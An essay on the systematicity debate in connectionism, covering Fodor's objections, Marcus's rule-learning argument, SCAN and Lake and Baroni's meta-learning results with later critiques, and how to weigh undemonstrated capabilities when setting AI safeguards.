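Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) made two objections in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. One is that the parts of a structure are not really present in the network's activations. Writing the sentence "John loves Mary" includes writing the word "John", but the activations (3, 1, 4, −2) don't contain (2, 2, 1, 1) as a separate piece, so it is unclear how that part could cause anything. Later experiments weaken this objection for some networks. When McCoy and colleagues changed one filler-and-role vector inside a language model, the model's answer usually changed as expected from the structure.

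Their other objection is that Smolensky shows only how a network could be systematic. A designer could equally build a network that has a state for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". They argue that an explanation has to show that systematicity follows from the theory as a matter of natural law. Hadley observes that if this argument is right, it is doubtful whether any other existing network model would do better. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) also rejected a later version of Smolensky's proposal, in which the vectors encode the tree structures of a symbol system.

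Many researchers offered working networks as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and remarks that it was generally unclear whether they met it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that network researchers had often tried to build structured representations, so the presence of structure could not be what divided the two sides. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* finds Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument faulty but argues that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's.

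*Systematicity* provides some empirical support for tensor products. In its simulations, ordinary feedforward and simple recurrent networks generalised less well than people did, while networks based on tensors overcame this limitation. This shows that the choice of architecture matters, but it doesn't meet the demand for a law.

A trained model can use a rule even if other networks with the same architecture don't. Requiring all of them to use it is therefore the wrong standard for judging one model, though it is reasonable for a theory of the human mind, which has to account for all normal minds.

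### Rules over variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more specific claim: people use rules with variables, such as "the output is the same as the input, whatever the input is", and a common type of network cannot learn them. His reason lies in how training changes weights. The change in a weight is proportional to the activation of the unit it comes from:

change in w = −η · (error signal) · x

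If an input is 0 in every training example, the weight on that input never changes. Suppose a simple network with separate weights for each digit learns to copy binary numbers that all end in 0, such as 0110 and 1100. It learns to put a 0 in the last place, and learns nothing about what to do when the last digit is 1. A person shown the same examples would probably copy 1111 correctly.

In 1999, Marcus and others argued that even infants use such rules. They played seven-month-olds syllables in a pattern such as AAB ("de-de-li", "wi-wi-di"), followed by new syllables. The infants tended to listen longer when the new syllables broke the pattern. The researchers concluded that infants learn relations between variables, such as "the first item is the same as the second".

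James McClelland and David Plaut replied that networks do need some overlap between old and new inputs, but that earlier learning can create it in the network's inner layers. The infants might also have relied on a property the experimenters had not controlled, such as loudness, or their hearing might already detect whether a syllable repeats the one before. If it does, AAB produces "same, different" and ABB produces "different, same", whatever the syllables are, and ordinary statistical learning can tell the patterns apart.

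McClelland and Plaut did not claim that any of these explanations was correct. A possible mechanism was enough to show that the experiment didn't favour rules over the alternatives. Marcus answered that networks that depend on overlap remain unsuitable for tasks where new items share nothing with old ones. The disagreement is partly about words, because a unit that signals "same as before" for any syllable does much of what a variable does.

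### SCAN: testing new combinations

Tests on larger networks made part of the dispute measurable. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions they call for. The commands use 13 words and follow a fixed grammar. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP, where LTURN is a left turn.

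The researchers trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, usually five times each, and varied which commands they left out of training. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration in each test.

| Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that take 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
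| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The commands in the random test closely resembled the training commands, so the networks' success on it is weaker evidence that they had learned the grammar than it seems. In a much harder test, networks that had learned "jump" and had seen "run twice" and "walk twice" almost never produced the right actions for "jump twice".

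"Turn left" was easier because the action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many combinations. Even so, in one typical run, the network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". High accuracy on new combinations therefore didn't mean that the network applied the rule consistently.

The networks improved gradually with more examples, whereas somebody who understands "twice" should need no examples of "jump twice". In the "jump" test, accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent when training included eight combinations with "jump", and to 88.4 per cent with 32.

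The "jump" test may also be unfair. Baroni (2019) explains in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* that a learner who has only seen "jump" alone could reasonably conclude that it doesn't combine with other words. Another version avoids this problem by leaving only the combination of "around" with "right" out of training, while both words still occur in many other commands. Lake and Baroni later tested an ordinary transformer, which still got about half of the left-out commands wrong.

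### Training networks to combine

Five years later, the same two researchers, Lake and Baroni, claimed to have met the challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights by a method they call meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The network is trained on many small artificial languages so that it learns to pick up a new one from examples.

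Each language has words for coloured circles and words that rearrange them. In the language that the researchers gave to people, for example:

- "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue;
- "dax fep" means red red red;
- "wif blicket dax" means green red green;
- "dax kiki lug" means blue red, because "kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side.

Somebody who has worked out the language can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug" as blue green red green. The network trained on 100,000 such languages, each time receiving study examples and a new string to interpret. Its weights stayed fixed during the final test, so it had to work out the new language from the examples in its input.

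The 25 people in the experiment answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The network scored 82.4 per cent when the researchers sampled answers from its probabilities. On strings that required longer outputs than the study examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

The perfect score comes from the most systematic of ten training runs, so it is better evidence of what one network can do than of how reliably the method works. The scores resemble human scores partly because the training targets included typical human errors at roughly the rate people made them.

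Lake and Baroni also tested MLC on SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical forms. The error rate on "jump" fell from 99.27 per cent with ordinary training to 0.22 per cent. For new words and word combinations in COGS, it fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. But MLC's error rate was 100 per cent on SCAN commands with longer outputs and on new sentence structures in COGS. They concede that meta-learning alone does not prepare a standard network for tasks unlike those it was trained on.

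A separate study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found a similar benefit from practice. After training on a range of related tasks, a network correctly handled colour–animal combinations missing from its study examples. Like people, it also did better when examples of the same kind were grouped in blocks.

### Objections to meta-learning for compositionality

Wovdt and colleagues examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. In 179 of them, the combination of rules for rearranging circles had already occurred in training, if one ignores the names of the words and colours. The network could therefore have memorised combinations of rules and used the study examples only to match words to them. Comparing its accuracy on the 21 languages with new combinations and on the other 179 would test this explanation more directly.

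They also ran each test string ten times. On the three worst languages, accuracy was 41, 52 and 54 per cent. In the worst case, the network confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times". But these are the lowest of 200 scores, and the researchers appear to have tested the version trained to imitate human errors, so some wrong answers were to be expected.

Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers, apart from a little random noise. They kept Lake and Baroni's study examples but generated 100 new test strings, and tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

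They studied one string more closely, of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue occurs in the study examples only by itself. The correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red. The network handled "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but when the first word was red instead, it gave the intended answer in only 46 per cent of 4,320 cases. Another 24 per cent fitted a grouping of the words that Lake and Baroni had not intended.

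In private correspondence, Lake suggested shuffling the order of the study examples. This raised the share of intended answers to 64 per cent. The fixed order had therefore made the network look worse than it was, but a systematic learner should not depend on the order in the first place. The choice of colour mattered too:

| Colour that occurs only by itself in the examples | Correct, fixed order | Correct, shuffled order |
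|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule itself. The training languages had contained only rules that produce between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". It failed even when it could have copied the answer from the study examples. A general difficulty with long outputs might explain the failure at nine, but it cannot explain the failure at one.

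The most telling result comes from networks the researchers trained themselves. When training left out rules that produce four circles, a network could not reliably learn such a rule, even though it had practised with shorter and longer ones. A network that had learned "repeat n times" with n as a variable should also be able to learn the rule for four.

Nobody tested people on these additional strings. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and this is hard to doubt for the missing four. But human accuracy might also vary on the longer strings, and Lake and Baroni claimed only human-like systematicity. The 2023 paper had already conceded that the method doesn't extend to tasks unlike those in training, so the failures at one and nine repetitions confirm a limit it had described in general terms. The failures on strings within the original language weaken its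 claim more.

Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks without special architectural constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. They tested one small architecture, which isn't enough to support such a broad conclusion about behaviour. They also mention that GPT-4 reached 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, but that result is from 2023.

Even if MLC had worked perfectly, they would not accept it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because nothing in the method guarantees or explains systematic behaviour. Wovdt and colleagues set a lower standard. They hold that one systematic network would prove nothing against Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism.

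The lower standard is more convincing. If a method almost always produced systematic networks, and children got comparable practice, that would explain why there are no punctate minds. Lake and Baroni suggest that children might improve through such practice, although they grant that their training procedure is not a realistic model of childhood. But the method has not yet proved reliable enough to support this explanation.

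### Should a capacity count before someone has shown it?

People disagree in the same way about evidence for capacities unrelated to human minds. Some accept an argument that a network could have a capacity, while others want to see a network that has it.

Existence theorems can apply too broadly to be strong evidence. The universal approximation theorem, for instance, covers even functions that follow no rule. A construction may also depend on assumptions that nobody notices until they build it, such as the exact arithmetic behind the stack encoding or the remainder operation in the short RASP program for PARITY.

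However, requiring a working example would exclude good evidence. If a proof is correct and its assumptions fit the network, then suitable weights exist even if nobody has written them down. A proof can also cover all input lengths, which no demonstration can do. Even a successful demonstration can miss failures. The MLC network answered Lake and Baroni's original test perfectly, but it always failed on 25 of 100 further strings in the same language.

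Nor does the lack of a demonstration show that a capacity is missing, because people may have searched badly. Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights for PARITY that their own training runs never found. How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the capacity exists, and let s be the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the probability is

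p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a network can represent a capacity. If it can, a thorough search has a 90 per cent chance of finding a working example, and a superficial search has a 10 per cent chance. If the thorough search finds nothing, the probability that the network can represent the capacity falls to 9 per cent. If the superficial search finds nothing, it falls only to 47 per cent. A critic who points out that nobody has demonstrated a capacity therefore has to say how hard people have looked, and by what methods.

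### When errors have unequal costs

How much evidence to require also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of C and a missed dangerous capability causes a loss of L, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of the capability exceeds C/L. If L is 100 times C, this threshold is 1 per cent, so safeguards make sense even after the thorough search above.

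AI developers already act on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) reports that OpenAI treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was how it defined that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that OpenAI took the same precaution with that model in cybersecurity.

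Labeling a model as a precaution can be right even if the model turns out to lack the capability, so the label is weak evidence that the model has it. Anyone who cites "High" as a finding about GPT-5.3-Codex needs to check whether OpenAI measured the capability or only declined to rule it out.
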